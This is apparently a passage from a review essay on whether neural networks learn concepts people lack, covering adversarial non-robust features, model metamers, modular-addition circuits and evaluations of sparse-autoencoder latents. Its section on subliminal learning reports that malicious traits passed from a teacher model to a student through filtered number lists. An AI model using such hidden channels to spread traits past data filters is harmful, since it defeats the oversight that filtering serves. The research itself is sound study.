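To test whether networks learn non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a classifier on normal photographs. For each training photograph, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the altered images look mislabelled, with a dog called a cat, for example. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels.

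They chose each image's target class either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, assigned every dog image to the class "frog".

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. If the alterations had exploited only malfunctions in the first classifier, the new one would have learned nothing from them about real cats.

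The result for fixed targets is more striking, despite the lower accuracy. In those training images, everything that looks like a dog has the label "frog", so a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call normal dogs frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The new classifier labelled 43.7% of them correctly. It must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in normal photographs.

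This is good evidence that networks can classify images using patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues go further and call the patterns incomprehensible to humans. They infer that no explanation of a model that relies on these patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Bereska and Gavves cite the work to support their model-centred definition, as an example of features that are meaningful to models but not to people.

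But nobody in the experiment tried to describe the patterns or teach them to anyone. In later discussion of the paper, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer presented models that learned to classify images from their finest detail alone, which shows roughly where some of the useful information is. In the terms used earlier, the experiment shows that the patterns are not yet understood, and they may turn out to be merely unfamiliar.

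### Features, bugs and artefacts

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the alterations had slightly strengthened cues that people also use. He trained a classifier that used only ten simple, provably robust features. When trained on the images with random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, so ordinary cues might account for a good part of the original result. With fixed targets it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so this objection does not undermine the fixed-target experiment.

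Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are malfunctions. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data from different random starting weights. When he tried these alterations on a newly trained network, they produced the intended mistake only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks of the same strength. They were also useless as training data, since a classifier trained on them labelled only 2.5% of normal images correctly.

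In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their account. If two networks rely on the same hidden pattern, altering that pattern should fool both, and a third network should be able to learn from the alteration. Nakkiran's alterations did not fool both networks, and a third network could not learn from them.

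Nakkiran repeated the original experiment and also found that the outcome depends heavily on the type of attack. When he limited the total size of the change to an image, the new classifier gave 33.2% of normal images their correct label and 27.3% the label that the training data had attached to their visible content. When he limited the change to each pixel instead, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. So the classifier learned the hidden patterns in both cases, but relied more on visible content in the second.

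Eric Wallace objected that the experiment was a case of distillation, in which one model learns what another has already learned. The first classifier had been trained on correct labels, and its alterations might have passed on what it learned to the second. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also worked when the two networks had different architectures, so the second couldn't simply have been recovering the first one's weights. It must instead have become sensitive to patterns that help with normal photographs, as they had claimed. This seems right, though it doesn't explain where the patterns come from.

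In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that some of the patterns may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, rather than noise or properties of the objects in the photographs. The Doppler effect is an example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed.

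Buckner's closest comparison for non-robust features is the Gibbs phenomenon. If we approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but it gives the wrong height for the signal there. Non-robust features could similarly predict the label because of how networks of a certain kind transform images.

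The accuracies Ilyas and colleagues report are compatible with this suggestion, since they show only that the patterns are useful to the networks tested. Buckner doesn't claim to have shown that the patterns are artefacts, and he takes seriously the alternative that they are real patterns people can't perceive. If they are artefacts, a theory of their origin would let people understand them, just as a theory of waves did for the train's horn.

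More recent work attributes adversarial examples to more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With alterations that other networks ignored, like those Nakkiran used, these figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

They also scored where each adversarial example falls between the two extremes. They trained four more networks from different starting weights, measured how far the alteration changed their average prediction, and divided this by the typical difference in prediction between normal images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the alteration exploits a quirk of one network, while a score near 1 means it also changes what the other networks detect. When an attacker could change each colour value by at most 3 steps out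 of 255, about 40% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Exploiting a quirk thus seems to take a smaller change, and stronger attacks mostly use patterns that networks share.

Alterations that exploited quirks were also fragile. After a random combination of small changes to the image, such as cropping, rotation and a shift in colour, the network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. With ordinary attacks, it kept the wrong label 95% of the time.

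Ilyas and colleagues also built a second training set meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues built such a set, the resulting classifier still relied on non-robust patterns. Its accuracy under attacks of up to 8 steps was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist attacks. This result makes it harder to treat non-robust features as a fixed set of properties of the data. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't determine the features, which depend on how a network processes the images.

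*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples instead arise from interference between features in superposition. Many tiny changes to an image can exploit this interference to produce false activity in a feature. In small models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed a network's robustness, and that changing its robustness changed the amount of superposition. On this account, the features under attack might be familiar ones, such as ears or wheels, and only the interference between them would look strange.

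### Asking people to predict the network's answer

Experimenters can test whether people find these patterns foreign. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people "fooling images", abstract designs that a classifier confidently labels as familiar objects. The classifier labeled one of them, a round golden blob, a "bagel". People had to choose between the classifier's label and one taken at random from the other images. They chose the classifier's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

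A person might pass this test by noticing only that bagels are golden. Zhou and Firestone therefore repeated it with the network's second choice as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still preferred the network's first choice more often than chance for 71% of the images. In another experiment, they showed people eight images that look like coloured television static and asked them to pick the one that matched a given label. People chose the matching image more often than chance for each of the eight.

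A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reports that the agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly by person and image. It attributes this weak agreement to educated guesses based on superficial properties such as colour, which the short list of possible answers made easier. In five further experiments that varied the images, the attack and the choice of answers, agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for these factors. People seldom agreed with the networks' label, even when several networks confidently gave the same label.

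Fooling images are not slight alterations of photographs, so they are a poor guide to the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports experiments with slightly altered photographs. The experimenters altered the photographs to mislead a group of networks, showed them to people very briefly, and asked them to choose between the true class and the attacker's class. For comparison, they applied the same alterations upside down, which had little effect on the networks. People chose the attacker's class more often when the alteration was the right way up.

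Human vision is therefore slightly sensitive to at least some of these patterns. The experimenters had put a simulation of the eye's blurring in front of the networks, which may have led the attack towards patterns people can detect. A pattern can also influence people without their having a concept of it. But the result suggests that whether people "use" a pattern is a matter of degree.

### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

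Model metamers are inputs that people can tell apart but that a network responds to in the same way, which makes them the reverse of adversarial examples. The term comes from the study of perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people can't tell apart.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activations at one layer while it processed a photograph. They took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activations at that layer. Later layers receive only what this layer passes on, so their activations matched too, and the network gave both images the same label. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should also have recognised the object in the adjusted image.

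People could often recognise the images for early layers. Recognition got worse for later layers, and for the last layers it was close to chance on a test with 16 categories. Many of the images for those last layers looked like noise. The result held for all ten vision networks in the main experiments, and networks trained without labels behaved similarly. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave comparable results when people had to identify a word from 793 possibilities.

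Feather and colleagues checked that this wasn't a failure of the method. They accepted a metamer only if the network classified it the same way as the original and its activations matched the original's far better than the activations of two randomly chosen stimuli matched each other. Different ways of adjusting the noise changed how the images looked, but people still couldn't recognise them.

Metamers are a real case of something like the interchangeable internal states that Pierucci and colleagues imagined, but what a photograph and its metamer share may still be easy to understand. A machine that sorts letters by postcode treats a love letter and a gas bill to the same street as equivalent. This would baffle someone who saw only the contents of the envelopes, but the rule is simple. Metamers mostly show what a network ignores and give little indication of what it uses.

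Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. Feather and colleagues found that the more easily other networks recognised a network's metamers, the more easily people did, and the relationship was close. They conclude that each network ignores some differences that the task does not require it to ignore, and that these vary from network to network. In this respect, metamers resemble Nakkiran's malfunctions more than the shared patterns of Ilyas and colleagues. Some changes to training and architecture made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but in every network those from late layers remained much harder to recognise than natural stimuli.

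### Preferences in lists of numbers

A new network learned something from the relabelled photographs, even though the data looked wrong to people. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in language models with data that look meaningless. They instructed a model, the teacher, to be fond of owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

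Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. When earlier training had made the teacher give malicious answers, its student began to give some too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the student's training data.

Students trained on the same lists generally acquired the trait only if they had started from the same base model as the teacher. This counts against the idea that the numbers contained a code for owls that language models can read and people can't.

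Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about networks that share their starting weights. Suppose a small change *d* to those weights turns the original model into the teacher, while the student still has the original weights. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in proportion to *JᵀJd*. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we take the product of the two changes:

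*d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²*.

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the two models had started from different weights, *J* would differ between them and the result wouldn't follow.

One experiment demonstrated the effect with a small classifier of handwritten digits. Using images of random noise, a student network learned to copy extra outputs of the teacher network that had nothing to do with digits. When the two networks had started from the same weights, the student could then identify more than half of a set of real digits.

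Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the transfer in language models and traced it to the small share of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the training removed most of the effect. Rewording the prompts was also usually enough to suppress it.

Researchers understand in general terms how the trait is passed on, but nobody can see any sign of owls by looking at a list of the numbers. The list may have no connection to owls except through its relation to one set of weights. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found were useful to networks with different architectures and helped to classify real photographs, so they are better candidates for something in the world that people have missed.

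### Adding with sines and cosines

Conversely, people can sometimes completely follow a method that looks foreign at first. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, nine hours after eight o'clock is five o'clock, since 8 + 9 = 17 and 17 − 12 = 5.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, examines small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that had learned this task with clocks of a prime size such as 113. The networks' weights and activations were full of regular waves. Nobody had programmed the networks to use waves, and people don't add in this way. The waves appear because the network represents each number as a rotation and combines the rotations, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes.

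The 12-hour clock is small enough to work through by hand. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 9 becomes 270°. The network doesn't store the angles themselves but their cosines and sines:

- for 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is −0.866;
- for 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1.

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

*cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.5)(0) − (−0.866)(−1) = −0.866*

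*sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.866)(0) + (−0.5)(−1) = 0.5*

The angle with this cosine and sine is 150°, which is five o'clock. The network does not need to subtract 12, because a full turn returns to the same place.

The network scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the combined rotation, then outputs the answer with the highest score. The correct answer, five o'clock, scores 1, only slightly more than four and six o'clock, which each score 0.866. Eleven o'clock, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

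A second rotation speed widens the gap between the right answer, five o'clock, and the others. Suppose each hour also counts as a turn of 150°. Six o'clock is then 150° from five o'clock, so it scores −0.866 at this speed and 0 in total. Five o'clock totals 2, and the next-highest total is 1, for three and seven o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, neighbours are only about 3° apart at the slowest speed, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998 at that speed. The main network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five speeds.

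The researchers had several kinds of evidence that the network worked this way. The matrix that produced the final scores had about ten independent directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of the five speeds. The activations that fed into it contained the cosines and sines of the sum *a + b*. When they replaced parts of the network with the corresponding steps of the algorithm, the network did as well as before and sometimes better. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the result as "a completely understandable algorithm".

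For some time, it was unclear how the network multiplies cosines and sines, as the identities require, because its ReLU neurons can't do this directly. At first, the researchers checked every possible input to confirm that the products were correct. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, a later analysis, found that the neurons together approximate an integral whose value is the quantity needed, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve.

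Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues, who named this algorithm the "clock", found an alternative they called the "pizza", and showed that a network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers in the earlier studies used three to eight speeds, while simpler networks without attention used every available speed, which would be 56 for a clock of 113 hours. A complete explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another that gives the same answers.

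Multiplication on the same kind of clock seemed to be a harder case. Researchers who searched networks that multiply for waves found a mixture of nearly all frequencies, and took it as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the choice of waves. The earlier analyses used waves that suit addition, which repeat as one counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. For multiplication, the numbers have to be put in a different order.

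A clock with seven hours shows why. If we start with 1 and repeatedly multiply by 3, subtracting sevens whenever possible, we get 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which is every number on the clock except zero. We can then multiply two of these numbers by adding their positions in the list. For example, 6 and 4 are in positions 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The list repeats after six places, so position 7 is the same as position 1, which holds the number 3. This is the correct answer, because 6 times 4 is 24, which is three more than 21. With the numbers in this order, the network's activity reduces to a few clean waves, and its algorithm is the one for addition, applied to positions.

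The method these networks used would have counted as a concept not yet understood until somebody looked at it in the right way. People had known the underlying mathematics for centuries, so only the networks' use of it was unfamiliar. But the researchers had advantages that they lack with a language model. They knew exactly what task the network had learned, and a clock of 113 hours has only 12,769 possible sums, few enough to check every one.

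## How many discovered units people can describe

A language model can have millions of latents, too many to examine one by one. Researchers therefore test how well people, or language models standing in for people, can understand each latent in a sample. Published pass rates range from about a third to 100%, and they depend heavily on which latents the researchers sampled, what they asked the judge to do and where they set the pass mark.

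### Ratings by people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine vision models, using the networks' own units rather than SAE latents. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then said which of two new images would activate it more. Thirty people judged each unit.

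When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 60% of the time and guessed correctly in half of the remaining cases. They did worse when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

In this version of the test, the two new images were those that activated the unit most and least in a very large collection. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People did not always understand a unit in the harder version, even if they had understood it well in the easy one. Zimmermann and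 colleagues conclude that people have only a limited understanding of a unit's overall behaviour.

The study also found no benefit from scale. The nine models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 times as many images as others, but none had units that were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest. This counts against Olah's idea, based on image classifiers, that concepts become clearer as models approach human ability. However, the study tested individual units, and a network that stores its features in superposition could have clear concepts even if its individual units are confusing.

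Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, compared the two directly. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of a transformer with a single layer. One of the researchers then rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each from the texts that activated it and the tokens it made more likely, and gave points for:

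- his confidence in the interpretation (up to 3);
- how well the activating tokens fitted it (up to 5);
- how well the tokens it made more likely fitted it (up to 3);
- how specific it was (up to 3).

He scored strong and weak activations separately, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered anything above 8 "quite interpretable", though they called this very subjective. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis about what the activations meant. Anthropic's summary of the work describes a neuron that could plausibly get this score, because it was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

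One person's taste cannot explain such a large difference between latents and neurons, but the sample left out some of the least promising latents. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 of the 4,096 latents that were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 that were active in fewer than one in a million. They report that almost none of the rarely active latents were interpretable, and suspect that these were by-products of SAE training. Counting those 292 as failures would reduce a pass rate of 90%, for example, to 83%.

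### Automated scores

Rating by hand is slow, so most later studies use automated interpretation. To score a description, a judge, usually a language model, uses it to make predictions about new texts. There are three common versions of the test:

- In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, the judge predicts how strongly the latent will be active at each token. The score is the correlation with its actual activity.
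- In detection, the judge predicts which texts will activate the latent at all.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

Detection and fuzzing require less compute than simulation and became common after 2024. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses a form of detection and reports the share of correct predictions.

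Bricken and colleagues also tested the descriptions by having the language model Claude use them to predict which tokens each unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models seem to be reasonable substitutes for human judges. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated an automated test on 30 latents, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini agreed with 97.3% of their predictions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with theirs. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations for 40 latents without seeing the automated scores. The automated scores matched each researcher's verdict on more than 92% of the latents. The study doesn't provide a general pass rate, because its sample was chosen to include latents with low, middling and high scores.

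### Finding the intruder

An automated score tests the latent and its description together, so a poor description can make a clear latent look obscure. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this with an intruder test, which needs no description. The judge sees four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't belong. For example:

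1. The recipe needs two *cups* of flour.
2. She ran the last three *miles* in the rain.
3. The tank holds forty *litres*.
4. He closed the *door* behind him.
5. The parcel weighs six *kilograms*.

The marked words show where the latent is active, except in the intruder, where the experimenter marks words at random. The fourth text is the intruder, because the marked words in the others are units of measurement. A judge could notice this without being able to put it into words. Paulo and Belrose count that as understanding the latent, which is a slightly weaker requirement than describing it.

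Suppose a judge works through 20 such lists for one latent and finds the intruder in 13. The latent's score is 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. It counts as interpretable if the pass mark is 30% or 50%, but not if it is 80%.

Paulo and Belrose also reached an average of 65% when they acted as judges themselves, for 56 latents of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The pass rate is therefore 33% if the pass mark is 80%, and 86% if it is 30%.

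The lower mark lets through latents that nobody understands. A judge who guesses on ten lists has a 32% chance of finding three or more intruders, but a 3% chance of finding five or more. For latents in a protein model, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a pass mark of 50%. A weaker test of whether judges beat chance would have passed 61 of the 141 latents.

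The results also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the 56 latents much as Paulo and Belrose did, with a correlation of 0.85, but usually found fewer intruders. The small model Llama 3.1 8B found only 27%, little better than guessing, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that hardly any of the latents were interpretable. Activation strength also made a difference, since people found 78% of intruders when the examples came from a latent's strongest activations.

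### Recent pass rates

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, scored latents from a million-latent SAE trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a standard SAE with designs that store fewer learned numbers, using 75 latents in all. The table lists their results with those of the intruder test.

| Study | Model | Judge | Pass mark | Share passing |
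|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | SmolLM2 135M | The two researchers | At least 30% of intruders found | 86% |
| Paulo and Belrose | SmolLM2 135M | The two researchers | Over 80% of intruders found | 33% |
| Tian and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Language model | Automated score of at least 0.9 | 65% |
| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, standard design | Pythia 70M | Two language models | Any label at all | 100% |
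| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, most compressed design | Pythia 70M | Two language models | Any label at all | 84% |

The 100% rate comes from the easiest test. The judges saw only the 15 texts that activated each latent most strongly, and a latent passed if they could suggest any concept for it.

The 65% rate applies to only part of the SAE. Tian and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, of which 1,347 scored at least 0.9. They excluded latents that activated too rarely to yield 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the texts. The rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the excluded latents would have passed, to 93%, if all of them would have. The filtering served a different purpose, so it isn't a flaw in the study, but we can't treat 65% as the share of all latents that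 people can describe.

The method for finding units also affects the result. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports higher detection and fuzzing scores for transcoders than for SAEs. In vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to human-labelled concepts, then changed one attribute of an image at a time to test whether the matched latents responded correctly. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse, and moderate-sized ones best balanced covering many concepts with responding selectively. As with Network Dissection, the results depend on the quality and detail of the human labels.

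All the language models in the table are small by current standards, so the rates could be quite different for today's largest models.

### Good scores from untrained networks

If high scores showed that an SAE had found what a network learned, an SAE trained on an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on versions of it with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test descriptions of them.

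In the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word looked different every time it occurred. The scores in this control fell close to chance.

The two controls suggest an explanation. A network with random weights receives the same list of numbers whenever the word "cat" occurs, and later layers preserve some of that pattern. An SAE can learn a latent that responds to this pattern, and "the word *cat*" describes that latent very well. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while latents from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. The trained networks had apparently learned something more abstract, but the scores did not reflect this.

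Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer. They also found many latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues likewise saw a clear gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. So the problem may be worst in larger models, where researchers depend most on automated scores.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which the language model is trained but parts of the SAE are not. In one version, the latents' directions had to stay close to their random starting points. This version's average automated score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The descriptions were just as natural, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

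People can understand what many of the latents respond to, even in a random network, and these experiments don't show that the descriptions are wrong. But a good description is poor evidence that the network learned the concept or that the latent is one of the network's own units. A 90% pass rate would therefore mean that people can describe 90% of an SAE's latents, not 90% of what the network has learned.

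### Descriptions that do not fit

A description is usually based on texts that activate a latent, so it can miss cases where the latent should be active but isn't. To look for such cases, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the activating texts for each latent, without a description, and had it write ten similar texts. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the latent.

Most latents did well. Of the 1,347 with good descriptions (automated scores of at least 0.9), 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Failures may be more common among the latents that the researchers set aside, and SAEs with larger dictionaries did worse on average.

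People compared 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent with the original examples, and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable." They gave the same rating to 83% of texts that had activated the latent, so flaws in the new texts do not explain the failures.

One known cause is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. A latent for mathematics may not activate on texts about algebra because the SAE has a separate latent for algebra, and training penalizes activating both. A person who read only the activating examples would label the first latent "mathematics" and not notice that it misses algebra. If the general latent were for harmful requests, someone using it to detect them would miss some.

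Descriptions can also be too broad. In preliminary tests, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the automated descriptions as well as the examples, and the new texts were less likely to activate the latents than with the examples alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports some incorrect labels, and a latent that was active on "living room" in English but not in French. That latent seems closer to an English phrase than to the concept that the label "living room" would suggest.

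Some public descriptions have little evidence to support them. *Follow the Features* (2026) used latents to select training data for language models and looked up the four that mattered most. Three had no recorded activations to check a description against. The fourth had a description and recorded activations, but the two didn't clearly match.

A description that predicts a unit's activity may still poorly predict the effect of intervening on it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reproduced Anthropic's basic results on finding and steering latents, using public SAEs for Llama 3.1. But the effects of steering varied with the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

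### The simplest latents

Some latents respond to a single word and its variants. Because we know the word, we can check these latents' descriptions and causal roles unusually clearly. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a strict definition and found 364 such latents in GPT-2 Small. Only 64% of the latents' public descriptions contained the word. This is low for latents that should be the easiest to describe, although a description can be correct without naming the word.

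The researchers also removed single-token latents one at a time in several models and measured the change in the model's score for the word. They then compared this with the effect of removing other latents that were about as active. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer, removing the single-token latents lowered the word's score significantly more. So these simple latents with clear meanings generally affect the output.

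However, the effect was often small. The score changed by more than 0.1, enough to alter the word's odds by about 10%, for 58% of number latents but only 13% of ordinary-noun latents. Other latents could also compensate when one was removed. With LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, the word stayed within twice its previous rank after 96 to 98% of removals, measured from the activations at that layer. For two Gemma 2 models with the GemmaScope SAEs, the figure was 62 to 71%. Cho and colleagues suspect that differences in SAE training explain the gap, though the language models also differed.

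### Dense latents

Low scores can mislead too. Most SAE latents are active on few tokens, but some, called dense latents, are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Lists of the texts that activate a dense latent seldom show a pattern, and many researchers suspected that these latents were noise from SAE training.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dense latents are just a product of SAE training. Working with Gemma 2 2B, the researchers removed the region of activation space that an SAE's dense latents occupied and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the region occupied by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. So dense latents result from the model's activations, and not just from how the SAE is trained.

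Sun and colleagues then looked for meanings that a list of activating words would not reveal. Some dense latents tracked how far a token was from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others made words starting with a particular letter more or less likely. For one of these, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R. Both roles are easy to describe, but a judge who looked only for a common topic in the activating texts would probably miss them.

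Other dense latents seemed to change their meaning from text to text. They came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards one side of a pair and asked a language model which side's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the answer was unclear only 2 to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80% of the time when they came from other texts.

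If this interpretation is right, each pair works like a variable in a program, which holds whatever the current text requires. People can understand that role even though no single topic describes the pair. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents instead represent some general property that is hard to interpret.

Researchers had less success describing latents that have little direct effect on which token comes next. These made up 40% of the dense latents in the SAE for one late layer. Removing some of them changed the model's confidence in its predictions, but removing others barely affected it, and the role of this second group remains uncertain.

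### What an undescribed latent might be

Most of these rating studies rely mainly on activating texts, so they would give low scores to many dense latents whose roles are easy to state. The automated judge can also make mistakes. Tian and colleagues examined latents that had low automated scores but responded reliably to similar texts, and most looked interpretable. *DECODE* (2026) points out that a low score doesn't show whether the SAE or the model that wrote the description is at fault, and that there is no correct answer to check against.

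When the SAE is at fault, the latent may be noise, active on texts with nothing in common. It may also capture only an arbitrary part of a familiar concept. For example, one latent might be active for half of all mentions of dogs and another for the other half, with no clear rule to separate them. Neither would have a good description. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that badly chosen units account for some low scores. Latents that reappeared when they retrained the SAE with other random seeds had better descriptions, and were about 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect detection score as those that did not reappear.

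The remaining possibility is that the latent stands for a concept people lack. A rating study can't distinguish this from noise or a bad cut, because all three produce low scores. Researchers would have to check whether the latent reappears with other seeds, whether it affects the output, and whether its position in the text or its effects on later tokens explain it. Sun and colleagues did much of this work for dense latents, and the number without an explanation fell. They suggest, but have not tested, that some of the remaining latents may have an ordinary role in directing the model's attention.

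## How much of a language model's internal state can be put into words

Rating studies cover only the latents that a method returns, and these never add up to exactly the original activations. So even if people could describe every latent, a model could hold information that no rater has seen. Researchers have measured what SAEs leave out and have also tried to put whole activations into words without a dictionary of latents.

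### What a dictionary leaves out

The difference between an activation and an SAE's version of it is the reconstruction error. A common measure of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained:

*FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²*,

where *x* is the activation, *x̂* the reconstruction, *x̄* the average activation, and *E* an average over many texts. Perfect reconstructions score 0, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 1. Suppose an activation differs from the average by (3, 4), which has a squared length of 25, and the reconstruction misses the activation by (1, 2), which has a squared length of 5. The unexplained fraction is then 5/25, so the SAE explains 80% of the variance in this case.

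Researchers also replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse its predictions become. If the prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 7.0 when they delete the activation, and is 2.5 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 90% of the loss. That percentage can overstate the reconstruction's quality, because even a small increase in loss can be significant. In the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, an increase from 2.71 to 3.02 undid most of the model's training.

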